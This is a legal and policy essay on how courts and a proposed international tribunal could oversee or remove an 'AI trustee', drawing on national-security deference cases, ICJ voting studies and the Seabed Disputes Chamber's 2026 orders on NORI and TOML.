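Britain has the clearest example of national security concerns protecting a home company without any prejudice from the judges. In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major corruption, dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company. Saudi officials had threatened to stop sharing intelligence about terrorism. Two campaign groups challenged the decision, and in April 2008 the High Court ruled that giving in to the threat was unlawful. Three months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling, accepting that the head of the office could lawfully stop the investigation to protect British lives.

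The law lords could reach their decision by accepting that officials were better placed to judge the danger, without liking BAE or distrusting the people who had sued. An American judge could reason in the same way if told that replacing an AI company's directors would help China. The government might present classified evidence that the claimant could not answer, or use the state secrets privilege to end the case, as it did in the claim against Jeppesen over the CIA's flights.

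Courts also defer to governments on national security when doing so hurts a technology company. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the US market. The justices gave considerable weight to the government's judgment that China might use the app to collect Americans' data.

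But judges do not accept every security claim a government makes against a foreign company. In March 2021 a federal judge in Washington blocked the Pentagon's decision to list the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a military company, because the Pentagon's evidence was thin.

Two American courts treated such arguments about advanced AI differently in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related measure while the case continued, giving weight to the military's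 need to manage its own suppliers during a conflict.

Anthropic is a leading American company, but it did not benefit from deference to the government's expertise, because the government was on the other side. Deference favours whatever the government wants, so it would help an AI trustee that had the government's support and could help remove one that had lost it, even if that trustee had been loyal to humanity.

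Courts' deference to the government is a greater danger to a claim on behalf of all humanity than prejudice against foreigners. An American donor or an attorney general could bring the case and avoid that prejudice, but they would face the same government evidence about national security as a Kenyan claimant.

### Changing the law for a company

After the September 11 attacks, American telephone companies helped the National Security Agency, the US electronic spy agency, monitor communications without warrants. Customers sued AT&T and other companies. In 2006 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case against AT&T, although the government argued that hearing it would expose state secrets.

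In July 2008 Congress passed a law that let the companies escape these claims if the attorney general certified, for example, that the government had asked for their help and told them it was lawful. The law applied to what the companies had already done. The court that had been willing to hear the customers dismissed their cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity two years later.

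A company that lobbies for a change in the law does not always benefit from it. SNC-Lavalin, an engineering company facing corruption charges, lobbied Canada to let prosecutors suspend such charges against companies that agreed to reform. Canada changed the law in 2018, but prosecutors refused to offer SNC-Lavalin an agreement. The prime minister's office pressed the attorney general, Jody Wilson-Raybould, to overrule them, but she would not. In December 2019 part of the company pleaded guilty to fraud and accepted a fine of C$280 million.

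A legislature could go further than any judge to protect an AI trustee, by abolishing the claim or even declaring that the company no longer held its technology in trust. But a legislature needs a majority and usually has to act in public, and rescuing the telephone companies took more than two years. An official can submit a statement about national security within days. Judges' deference to such statements is therefore probably the most serious form of home bias for an AI trustee. If a judge is not persuaded, the government can still seek new legislation.

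### Home courts that rule against their own companies

American judges have ruled against their country's most valuable technology companies. In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington, Amit Mehta, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In 2025 a judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought. He also ruled that it could not build a permanent library of pirated books, and the company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

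These cases are good evidence against the view that a home court will always protect a leading AI developer. They are weaker evidence about whether a court would remove a trustee. The authors sued for money, and the US government brought the case against Google, so Judge Mehta did not have to overrule officials who wanted to protect the company.

The Google case also shows how cautious a judge can be even after finding serious wrongdoing. The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its web browser, Chrome. In September 2025 he refused, but he restricted Google's exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. One reason for his caution was that companies with AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google. A private claimant who asks a court to take an entire AI business from its directors is asking for more than the government did, and will need an extremely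 strong case.

No study has tested how courts treat a defendant that the government considers vital to national power. The existing samples consist mainly of ordinary disputes over patents, contracts and injuries, in which officials rarely care who wins. Cases against national champions are too few and too varied for reliable statistics. Even a careful count of wins and losses would mislead, because it would leave out investigations that ended before trial, such as the one into BAE.

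### Judges at the International Court of Justice

An international court might not avoid national loyalty, because its judges have nationalities too. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) tested the votes of ICJ judges and found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appointed them. When their own states were not involved, the judges tended to favour states with a similar level of wealth. Posner and de Figueiredo found weaker evidence that judges favoured states with similar political systems and cultures, and little or no sign that military alliances or regional groups influenced them.

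Later researchers have mostly confirmed the main result. Ma and Guo's *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* examined cases from 2005 to 2016 and also found that judges favoured their home or appointing states, and states that shared their home country's majority language.

Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, gives politics a larger role than Posner and de Figueiredo did. He compared judges' votes in divided cases up to January 2023 with their home countries' votes in the UN General Assembly. The judges disagreed along much the same lines as their governments, from more pro-Western to more anti-Western. This does not prove that governments tell judges how to vote, because a judge who grew up and trained in a country may sincerely share its view of international law.

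Some judges have also ruled against the states that chose them, as Bruno Simma did in Sudan's case. Claus Kress, whom Myanmar chose, voted with the majority that let Gambia's genocide case against it continue in 2022.

The ICJ's advantage over a national court is that its judges have different national loyalties. The judges of a company's home court usually all come from that country, but no two of the ICJ's fifteen permanent judges may have the same nationality. Dothan's *The Motivations of Individual Judges and How They Act as a Group* describes the argument that a judge on a large and diverse panel has few chances to change the result in favour of their home state. The choice of judges would matter just as much in a new tribunal for AI trustees.

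Other international judges may be less political. *US Influence In International Trade Courts*, a paper on the World Trade Organization's appeal judges, cites 2008 research by Erik Voeten that found geopolitics did not seem to affect judges at the European Court of Human Rights. But most of that court's member states were then European democracies in the same human-rights system, so their governments had more in common than the United States and China do.

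A diverse panel also gives less protection if many of its judges come from countries with the same interest. When the ICJ divided eight to eight over the Marshall Islands' nuclear disarmament claim against Britain in 2016, the judges from Britain, the United States, France, Russia, China and India, which all had nuclear weapons, voted to dismiss it. So did the judges from Japan and Italy, which had none but relied on American nuclear protection. The judges gave legal reasons, and they may have voted the same way in a case about something else. But a claim against an AI trustee could divide the Court similarly, with judges from the few countries that have advanced AI opposing most of the others.

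## How does the international court for deep-seabed mining deal with companies?

Mining companies and the international body that regulates them can sue each other in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The Chamber cannot remove a company on its own initiative. The regulator can end a company's contract, and the company can ask the Chamber to review that decision before it takes effect.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber is part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg, whose 21 judges choose 11 from among themselves to sit in it. It is the closest working model of a court for AI trustees, because private companies can bring cases to it and it deals with a resource that a treaty reserves for all humanity. It first ruled in a dispute between opposing parties in July 2026, after two companies sued to stop the regulator from investigating them.

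### Who manages the seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the deep seabed be the common heritage of mankind. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the idea in 1982. Under Part XI of the Convention, no state or company may own any of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the treaty calls the Area. Mining companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

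The International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, manages these minerals on humanity's behalf. All the Convention's member states belong to it. Its 36-member Council approves contracts, with advice from the Legal and Technical Commission, a committee of experts.

A company that wants to explore the Area needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from a state that is a party to the Convention. The state must make the company obey the rules. In 2010 Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, wanted to know how much it might owe if a company it sponsored caused damage. The Authority's Council asked the Chamber, which advised in 2011 that a sponsor must exercise due diligence but doesn't have to guarantee the company's behaviour.

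A contractor has no title of its own to the minerals and may do only what the Convention, the Authority's rules and its contract allow, as the judges noted in ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026). A contractor's position is therefore more like South Africa's in Namibia than that of an AI company, which owns its models.

### Who can sue whom

Article 187 of the Convention lists the disputes that the Chamber can hear:

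- One member state can sue another over the rules for the Area.
- A member state and the Authority can sue each other for breaking those rules, and the state can also sue if the Authority exceeds or misuses its powers.
- The Authority and a contractor can sue each other over their contract. They can also sue over conduct that relates to activities in the Area and either targets the other side or directly affects its legitimate interests.
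- A company with a sponsor can sue if the Authority refuses it a contract.
- A state or a sponsored company can claim compensation for damage from the Authority's wrongful acts.

States accept the Chamber's jurisdiction by joining the Convention, which forbids reservations unless one of its articles expressly allows them. A member therefore cannot exclude the Chamber's jurisdiction, as the UAE excluded the ICJ's when it joined the Genocide Convention. Companies accept the system when they apply for a contract, because every applicant must promise to comply with the rules and the Authority's decisions. If a dispute is only about what a contract means, either side can take it to commercial arbitrators, who must refer any question about the Convention to the Chamber.

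Article 189 limits what the judges can review. They may not rule on how the Authority uses its discretionary powers, substitute their own judgment for the Authority's, or declare its regulations invalid. They may decide whether the Authority breached the contract or the Convention by applying a rule to a particular contractor, and whether it exceeded its jurisdiction or misused its powers. They can also award damages or another remedy.

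### How a contractor can lose its contract

Under Article 18 of Annex III to the Convention, the Authority may suspend or terminate a company's rights on only two grounds. The first is that the company, despite warnings, has seriously, persistently and wilfully violated fundamental terms of its contract and the rules, for example by selling shiploads of nodules when its contract only allows exploration. The second is that it has disobeyed a final, binding decision in a dispute. For lesser violations, or instead of suspending or terminating rights, the Authority can impose a fine in proportion to the violation.

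The company can challenge the penalty before the Chamber. The Authority may not carry out a fine, suspension or termination until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to use all its legal remedies. The exception is emergency orders, which the Council can issue to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Once a termination takes effect, the Authority can offer the area to another contractor. The company must give the Authority its survey data, but it keeps its ships, staff and expertise.

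This test is much harder to meet than the welfare test that the Privy Council applied to Jacob Letterstedt's trustee. A contractor could serve humanity badly for years through carelessness without wilfully violating anything.

Under the Convention, the Authority's Assembly can suspend the membership rights of a state that has grossly and persistently violated Part XI, but only after the Chamber has found that it did so. In South Africa's case, by contrast, the court gave its opinion only after the removal.

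### The inquiry into two contractors

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with exploration contracts. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which signed its contract in July 2011, and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), which signed in January 2012. Each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. Neither contract allows commercial mining. The Authority has been working on rules for commercial mining since 2014 and has not finished them.

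In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for mining in international waters. The Metals Company soon announced that it would seek permission under a 1980 American law through another subsidiary, TMC USA. *Deep sea mining in 2026* (Murray, 2026) traces the Authority's inquiry largely to this move.

The Council asked in July 2025 for information from contractors that might be breaking their duty to act within the Convention's framework. In January 2026 the Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors, and each replied that it knew of nothing that put it at risk of non-compliance. NORI and TOML added that the Secretary-General had no power to supervise them actively. The Commission nevertheless decided that two contractors needed "specific attention", and on 16 March NORI and TOML each received three more questions:

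- Had it done or planned anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside the Convention?
- Had it done or planned anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights in its own contract area?
- Might it have shared exploration data with anyone outside the contract, or did it plan to?

These questions were presumably asked because TMC USA was applying to mine parts of the same seabed. Greenpeace's *Inquiry on Potential Breaches by ISA Contractors* (2026) accused the two contractors of supporting a rival system while relying on their rights under the Authority's system, which in practice kept the areas available for their sister company. Greenpeace campaigns against deep-sea mining, and the Authority has not found that either contractor broke its contract.

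NORI responded in April by asking what procedure the Commission was following and what legal basis it had. The Commission's chair replied in May that she could not take a position before the members met. Five days later, NORI gave notice of a dispute. Both companies filed claims with the Chamber on 5 June, though some accounts give 30 May, the date on the documents.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

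In their main claims, NORI and TOML want the Chamber to declare that the Authority singled them out unlawfully. They also want it to stop the Authority from acting on the inquiry until the companies have been told the inquiry's factual and legal basis and had a fair chance to respond. The Chamber has not yet decided these claims, and the companies asked for provisional measures until it does. On 18 July 2026, six weeks after the companies sued, the eleven judges unanimously issued two nearly identical orders. The table compares the orders with what each side had requested.

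| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Suspend the inquiry | Not granted, but the Authority must follow due process |
| Keep the inquiry's findings from being published or used | Not granted |
| Stop the inquiry from harming NORI's application to extend its contract | No specific ban, but the Authority must follow due process |
| Forbid the Authority to make the dispute worse | Granted, and binding on the companies too |
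| Make the companies pay the Authority's costs | Not granted; each side pays its own |

The judges also ordered the Authority to clarify its procedure and its questions, so that each company could give meaningful answers within a reasonable time.

NORI asked for protection even before this ruling, and its request put its own contract extension at risk. The contract was due to expire on 22 July. On 29 June the Chamber's president, David Attard, responded to the request by telling everyone to avoid steps that might hinder a later order. The Authority took this to cover NORI's application for an extension, so it advised the Commission to stop considering it. NORI then had to ask the Chamber to confirm that the Authority could go ahead. The Commission decided to resume its work, and NORI withdrew that second request.

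### Is fairness a matter of discretion?

The Authority argued that the Chamber had no jurisdiction because Article 187 covers disputes about "activities in the Area", which the Convention defines as exploring for and exploiting minerals, and asking a company questions is neither. The judges answered that exploration gives a contractor procedural as well as substantive rights, including a right to due process if the Authority investigates how the contractor has performed its contract. Their answer is persuasive, because on the Authority's reading a contractor might have no one to complain to about an unfair investigation until it had already lost something.

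Article 189 was a more serious obstacle, because deciding whether to investigate a contractor is clearly discretionary. The Authority said the drafters did not want the Chamber to micromanage it. The judges agreed that they could not decide whether the inquiry was wise or whether NORI had complied with its contract. But they held that the Authority has no discretion to ignore due process, so reviewing the inquiry's fairness was "extraneous" to its discretionary powers.

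In *Can a Private Company Litigate the Common Heritage of Mankind?* (2026), Rozas Porras, a doctoral researcher in Turkey, calls this distinction elegant but warns that a great deal depends on it. Rozas Porras points out that each new procedural duty leaves the Authority fewer decisions it can make without review by judges. If the Authority had to disclose all its evidence before asking a company anything, for example, judges would in effect be deciding when it could investigate.

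The orders do not go that far. The judges relied heavily on the March 2026 decision in which the Council told the Commission to ensure "due process, transparency and fairness at every stage". They also cited the Authority's own documents, including a report in which its Secretary-General warned of a conflict of interest when one body both approves contracts and enforces them. Rozas Porras finds this reassuring because the Chamber held the Authority to its own promises and did not import the rules that protect foreign investors in arbitration. It is less clear what the judges would have done if the Council had promised nothing.

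The Authority had also assured the Chamber that it would treat both companies fairly and keep NORI's extension separate from the inquiry. The judges welcomed these assurances but found them too general, since the Authority still had not answered NORI's request for clarification. They reasoned that money could not adequately compensate a company for losing its chance to influence the Authority's decision.

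The orders do not finally settle any of these questions. At this stage the Chamber only had to find that it appeared to have jurisdiction and that the claimed rights were plausible. It could still reach a different conclusion on Article 189 when it decides the main claims, although Antsygina considers that unlikely in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*.

### After the orders

Both sides claimed success. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) emphasised the companies' right to due process and the finding that this right was in imminent danger. The Authority replied that its inquiry "remains in effect" (Ocean Mining Intel, *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders*).

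Shortly after the ruling, the Council extended NORI's contract for five years from 22 July 2026, according to Antsygina. The Commission had recommended the extension, and the inquiry had produced no finding against NORI. Antsygina thinks the Chamber indirectly helped NORI get the extension by requiring a fair process that kept the decision separate from the inquiry. This separation was fair to NORI, but the Authority therefore renewed a contract while still investigating whether the contractor was undermining the system. The extension does not protect NORI from later termination. TOML's contract runs until 11 January 2027.

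The Chamber required both sides to report by 31 August on how they had complied. Those reports do not seem to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the Authority has clarified its questions or the companies have answered them.

The main claims may also test whether The Metals Company can keep its subsidiaries legally separate. NORI and TOML are separate companies from TMC USA, and a company is not normally responsible for what its sister company does. Judge Kriangsak Kittichaisaree wrote in a declaration attached to the orders that the Chamber may have to consider whether the arrangement amounts to "an evasion of treaty obligations". If a contractor can have another subsidiary do what it promised not to do, the regulator's power to terminate its contract is much weaker.

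### A company resisting oversight

Contractors trying to halt an investigation of themselves were therefore the first to bring a case against an opponent in the Chamber. Rozas Porras uses the term "contractual temptation" for the risk that companies will gradually turn a system for managing humanity's property into a set of private rights against the regulator. Each request for fairness may be reasonable, but together they could lead the Authority to treat contractors as customers with a right to predictable service. He accepts that contractors are entitled to fairness and thinks the Chamber protected it without letting them veto the inquiry.

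Louisa Casson of Greenpeace has described the lawsuits as a distraction from The Metals Company's American plans. Antsygina thinks they were both a sincere attempt to protect the contractors' rights and a strategic move, since they took up the Authority's time and supported the company's claim that it was being treated unfairly. The unanimous orders are good evidence that the complaint about procedure was at least plausible, but the judges did not examine whether the contractors had anything to hide.

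The rules make it likely that contractors will use the Chamber most, though two related lawsuits are too few to confirm this. A contractor knows when the Authority has harmed it, can afford lawyers and may have a large investment to protect. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), contractors can now challenge the Authority early in an investigation, before its final decision. This protects contractors from unfair investigations, but a dishonest contractor could also use it to delay an investigation likely to find it in breach.

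### Who spoke for humanity

The companies and the Authority argued the cases in Hamburg on 2 and 3 July. The only other speaker was Lionel Aingimea, vice-president of Nauru (now Naoero), who had thirty minutes to speak. Article 190 of the Convention lets a sponsoring state take part in its company's case, and the Chamber rejected the Authority's request to keep Nauru out of the interim stage. Nauru supported NORI and hoped to benefit from its mining. Tonga did not speak, so the judges heard from no other state.

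The Authority acts on behalf of humankind under the Convention, so humanity had a representative of a kind. But the Authority was also defending its own conduct, and a regulator accused of unfairness may not make the same arguments as the people it represents. The Authority could also neglect those people by being too lenient with contractors, and then neither the Authority nor the contractors would have a reason to complain.

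A fisherman in Kiribati who fears that mining will drive away tuna cannot bring a claim under Article 187, because he has no contract with the Authority and is not applying for one. An environmental group cannot sue on his behalf either. In the proceedings for its 2011 advisory opinion, the Chamber refused to let Greenpeace and WWF take part, although it put their statement on the Tribunal's website.

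Kiribati itself could sue, since it is a member of the Convention. In 2011 the Chamber suggested that any member might be entitled to claim compensation for environmental damage to the Area, because the duty to protect that environment is owed to all. It also suggested that the Authority might have this right, because the Authority acts on behalf of mankind. No state has yet tested this. A state would have difficulty if its real complaint were that the Authority had investigated a contractor too gently, because Article 189 protects the Authority's discretion to be lenient as well as strict.

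### A licence from outside the system

The United States has never joined the Convention. President Ronald Reagan rejected its seabed rules in 1982, and the Senate has not approved the treaty, even though other states agreed in 1994 to change many of those rules. A 1980 American law lets a US agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), license American citizens and companies to mine in international waters without a contract from the Authority.

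On 21 January 2026 NOAA published a rule that let companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit together. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that TMC USA applied the next day. The company had increased its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, parts of which overlap with the areas covered by the NORI and TOML contracts. Other companies have also applied for American exploration licences.

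Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) gives mid-December as the expected date of NOAA's decision. That decision would only certify the application, a step before the permit, according to Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*. TMC USA expects the whole process to finish by the end of March 2027.

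American courts can still review what NOAA does. In September 2026 two conservation groups challenged NOAA's certification of an exploration application by TMC USA, arguing that the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). But a federal judge would apply American law, which does not require the company to get the Authority's permission.

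International law may still restrict what the United States can allow. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law requires even states outside the Convention to prevent pollution and assess the environmental effects of mining. Clouds of sediment from a mine can drift beyond the licensed area, so the licensing state cannot treat the damage as a private matter. Mathlouthi suggests that the Authority's Council could ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on this. The argument is fairly strong for pollution, but it does not give humanity a share of the minerals, which depends on the part of the treaty that the United States refused to join. Iceland also still could not sue the United States at the ICJ without US consent.

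Members can also respond by refusing to recognise rights to minerals taken from the Area outside the system, as the Convention requires. A refinery in a member state might therefore be unable to buy TMC USA's nodules lawfully, although The Metals Company is considering building a processing industry in the United States, which is not a member.

Terminating the NORI and TOML contracts would not require TMC USA to give up its American application. The Authority could then offer the same seabed to another contractor, perhaps a Chinese one, and two companies might claim the same nodules under different laws. The new contractor could bring a claim against the Authority before the Chamber, but the Chamber would have no jurisdiction over the United States.

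## How would a tribunal for AI trustees have to be built?

The trustee would have to accept the tribunal's jurisdiction before taking control of the AI, and parties other than states would have to be able to sue. The tribunal would also need the power to act before its final judgment, and a successor would have to be ready to replace the trustee. Nobody seems to have published a design with all of these features. Most proposals for governing AI internationally leave disputes to negotiation or to a political council, and none of those described below lets a court remove whoever controls the AI.

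### Courts in the existing proposals

The nearest thing to a court is the "adjudicator" proposed in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a plan from a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. The plan calls for a general treaty with a detailed protocol on safety, which would create the adjudicator along with a political council, a scientific commission, a regulatory agency and a joint laboratory. Only the laboratory could train AI systems above the limit for licensed developers, and it would do so for global benefit, which would effectively make it an AI trustee.

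The adjudicator would settle disputes between member states and hear cases from countries that lack adequate laws, for example on liability. But it could only report its findings to the council and recommend remedies or penalties. The council would also authorise the laboratory's most powerful systems, so a complaint about those systems would end up with the body that had approved them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the adjudicator in a few lines of an appendix and do not explain who would appoint the judges or whether anyone could dismiss the laboratory's managers.

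Draft treaties on AI give courts even less to do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban training AI above a set amount of computing power. Members that disagreed about the treaty would negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice, so any of them could refuse to go to court. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an executive council would decide whether a member had broken the rules and could make it give up hardware. That draft encourages members to take disputes to the ICJ, which would still need their consent. *Article III* of a similar draft from If Anyone Builds It would create an agency with a conference of members, an executive council and a technical secretariat, but no court.

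*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review for the Institute for Law and AI, sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research, and distributing benefits. None of the seven is a court, though Maas and Villalobos acknowledge that they left some models out.

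More recent proposals are similar. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting a network of government safety institutes pause the development of dangerous systems. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) builds on a Chinese proposal of July 2025 to argue for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but mentions dispute resolution only in passing. An article in Lawfare does propose a court, but inside an AI company, to interpret the ambiguous rules that the company's models follow. Such a court could make the models more predictable, but it would be poorly suited to removing the company's own directors.

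### Consent that lasts

A tribunal can make consent a condition of something the trustee wants. Athletes who compete in the Olympics, for example, must accept the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland. The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein challenged this system after a doping ban. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights held that she had not freely chosen arbitration, because refusing it would have ended her career, so the arbitrators had to give her a fair trial. It accepted that they were independent enough but found that she should have had a public hearing. A tribunal that obtained an AI company's consent by controlling its access to chips or customers would need to meet similar standards, or national courts would have good reason to ignore it.

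A government acting as trustee can consent to the tribunal's jurisdiction by treaty, but it may later leave the treaty. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states are more likely to join an agreement if they can leave it. He recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving a treaty that limits AI, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre. That notice period may suit a limit on computing power, but a trustee that expected a removal case could leave before anyone had gathered enough evidence to file one.

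The drafters could make it hard for states to leave by omitting a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks such a clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. But fewer states would join a treaty they could not easily leave. The Energy Charter Treaty has a better compromise, protecting existing investments for twenty years after a member leaves. An AI treaty could likewise let a state leave while the tribunal kept its power over trustees already in office.

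A company can consent by contract. To protect that promise from later changes to its charter, it could give an independent custodian a special share with the power to elect and dismiss its directors, much like the shares held by Anthropic's trust. The founding contract would require the custodian to vote as the tribunal ordered. A Delaware judge would then only have to enforce a shareholder's voting rights, not a foreign order to replace an American board. The drawbacks are that founders and investors would have to give up control before they knew what it was worth, and that the custodian might be disloyal too.

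### Who may sue, and on what ground

If only states could sue, few might want to bring a case against the country that supplied their AI. Complaint procedures are uncommon even in treaties on dangerous goods. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, compared eleven international instruments on subjects such as drugs, nuclear material and endangered species, and found a complaint procedure in only two. The tribunal could avoid relying on governments by having a public advocate and letting others apply for permission to sue, but every private case would then need a preliminary hearing.

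The tribunal would also need a ground for removal. The table gives three options.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | The trustee seriously broke its duty | A trustee that is honest but powerless stays in office |
| Incapacity | The trustee can no longer do the job, whatever the reason | A government can get an honest trustee removed by obstructing it |
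| Beneficiaries' welfare | Humanity would be better off with a successor | Judges decide what is good for humanity |

The welfare test worked for Jacob Letterstedt's daughter, but a tribunal for all humanity would have too much freedom if it could remove a trustee on that ground alone. A safer rule would require proof of misconduct or incapacity, and then a finding that removal would help the beneficiaries. The Uniform Trust Code already combines unfitness and the beneficiaries' interests in this way.

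Most civil courts decide a case on what is more likely than not. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence before they end a parent's rights, and the International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence when one state accuses another of a grave wrong such as genocide. If judges thought it 65% likely that an AI trustee had betrayed its trust, they would remove it under the ordinary standard but probably not under the stricter ones. A stricter standard reduces the risk of removing a loyal trustee, but it also helps a trustee that hides its records. The tribunal could use the ordinary standard for temporary restrictions and require clear and convincing evidence for removal.

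The tribunal could also make the trustee explain facts that only the trustee knows. Once a claimant had shown that the trustee treated similar customers differently, the trustee would have to justify the difference. Scholefield and colleagues report a similar argument by Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want to require developers to show that their AI is safe.

### Discretion and secret evidence

To stop judges from running the trust, the drafters could copy the seabed treaty's limits on reviewing discretionary decisions. But if the tribunal could examine only procedure, a trustee could favour its friends as long as it followed the rules for making decisions.

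English trust law offers a useful middle course. A judge normally leaves a trustee's choice alone but can set it aside if the trustee used its power for an improper purpose. Under this test, an AI trustee could delay a release to prevent misuse but not to give its own investors a head start. The test's weakness is that a careful trustee will record a respectable reason for everything it does, so a tribunal would need other evidence of its real reasons.

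Some of that evidence would be technical. Scholefield and colleagues warn that tests of AI systems are immature and that small changes to a prompt can alter the results. They also note that Britain's AI Security Institute says such tests cannot certify a system as safe. The tribunal could hear experts hired by each side, who would probably disagree, or appoint its own. It could also treat an expert body's findings as final. Under a 1971 treaty on psychotropic drugs, the World Health Organization's assessment is decisive on medical and scientific matters, while a UN commission of states decides what controls to impose. A similar arrangement would help judges who know little about AI, but whoever chose the experts could decide many cases.

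Some evidence would also be secret, because publishing a model's details could help someone steal or misuse it. Llerena would tell only those who needed the information to reduce the risk, such as the developer, its home state and perhaps countries in danger. Britain lets security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, challenge secret evidence for people who cannot see it. But the European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that detained terrorism suspects must still learn enough about the allegations to answer them.

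The trustee may refuse to hand over its records. When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, Serbia gave the ICJ minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out, and in 2007 the judges decided the case without ordering Serbia to supply the full text. A tribunal for AI trustees should have express power to assume that missing records would have hurt the side that withheld them. This would sometimes be unfair to a trustee whose home state had forbidden disclosure, but without this power any home state could end a case by classifying the evidence.

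Employees may be the best source of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cancel any contract term that stopped them from reporting a violation, and would offer them and their families asylum. It also provides for inspections with access within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agrees by consensus, so a country with a seat on that council could block an inspection of one of its own companies.

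### Suspension, judges and successors

A trustee could do a lot of harm during a long trial. Llerena points to the 1961 treaty on narcotic drugs, under which a UN commission can require states to control a substance provisionally while experts assess it, and suggests a similar power over AI models and chips. The tribunal could start by ordering the trustee to keep its records and stop signing exclusive contracts. It could then place an observer inside the company or, in an extreme case, hand daily decisions to a temporary manager. A full suspension might interrupt services that hospitals depend on, and rivals would ask for one just to slow a competitor.

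States could choose the judges. On the tribunal that has handled claims between Iran and the United States since 1981, each government appoints three of the nine members. Those six choose the three neutral members, or an outside authority does if they cannot agree. Governments trust such a tribunal because they helped choose it, but the neutral members may decide every important case. An independent commission could instead appoint the judges, as one does for the Caribbean Court of Justice, except for its president. A $100 million trust fund supports that court, so a government that dislikes a ruling cannot easily cut the court's budget. The United States and China would probably be less willing to accept judges they had not chosen.

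A mix of appointment and lottery would be sensible for a tribunal that oversees an AI trustee. A commission could appoint a pool of perhaps forty judges, and a public lottery could choose nine for each case, with no more than one from any country. Nobody could know in advance which judges to bribe or threaten. The drawback is that rulings would be less consistent, since different judges would hear each case.

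The internet's domain-name system has a method for preparing a successor. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the system, makes companies that run new domain endings deposit copies of their records with an independent agent. If a company fails, an emergency operator uses the copies to keep websites working, as happened with .wed in 2017. An AI trustee could similarly deposit its models and the instructions for running them, though every copy would be another target for thieves. The successor would also need staff and an enormous amount of computing power, so it would have to rehearse the transfer.

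### A complaint from Nairobi

Suppose the Californian company has become an AI trustee under a founding contract. It has accepted the tribunal, given a custodian the special share and promised every country access on equal terms. In January it releases a model far better than any other at designing medicines, but only to customers in the United States. A research hospital in Nairobi offers to meet the same security conditions as an American hospital, but the company still refuses it access.

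The tribunal gives the hospital permission to sue because the hospital has a written refusal and is not a competitor. If only states could sue, the Kenyan government would have to decide whether the case was worth a dispute with the United States. Under the system Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, Kenya could bring a dispute only against another member state, and the dispute could end only in a recommendation to the council.

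The company replies that its shareholders have just voted to cancel its acceptance of the tribunal. The argument fails because the company accepted the tribunal in a contract with the custodian, and the custodian has not agreed to cancel it. If the company had accepted the tribunal only in a charter that the shareholders could amend, the vote would have ended the case.

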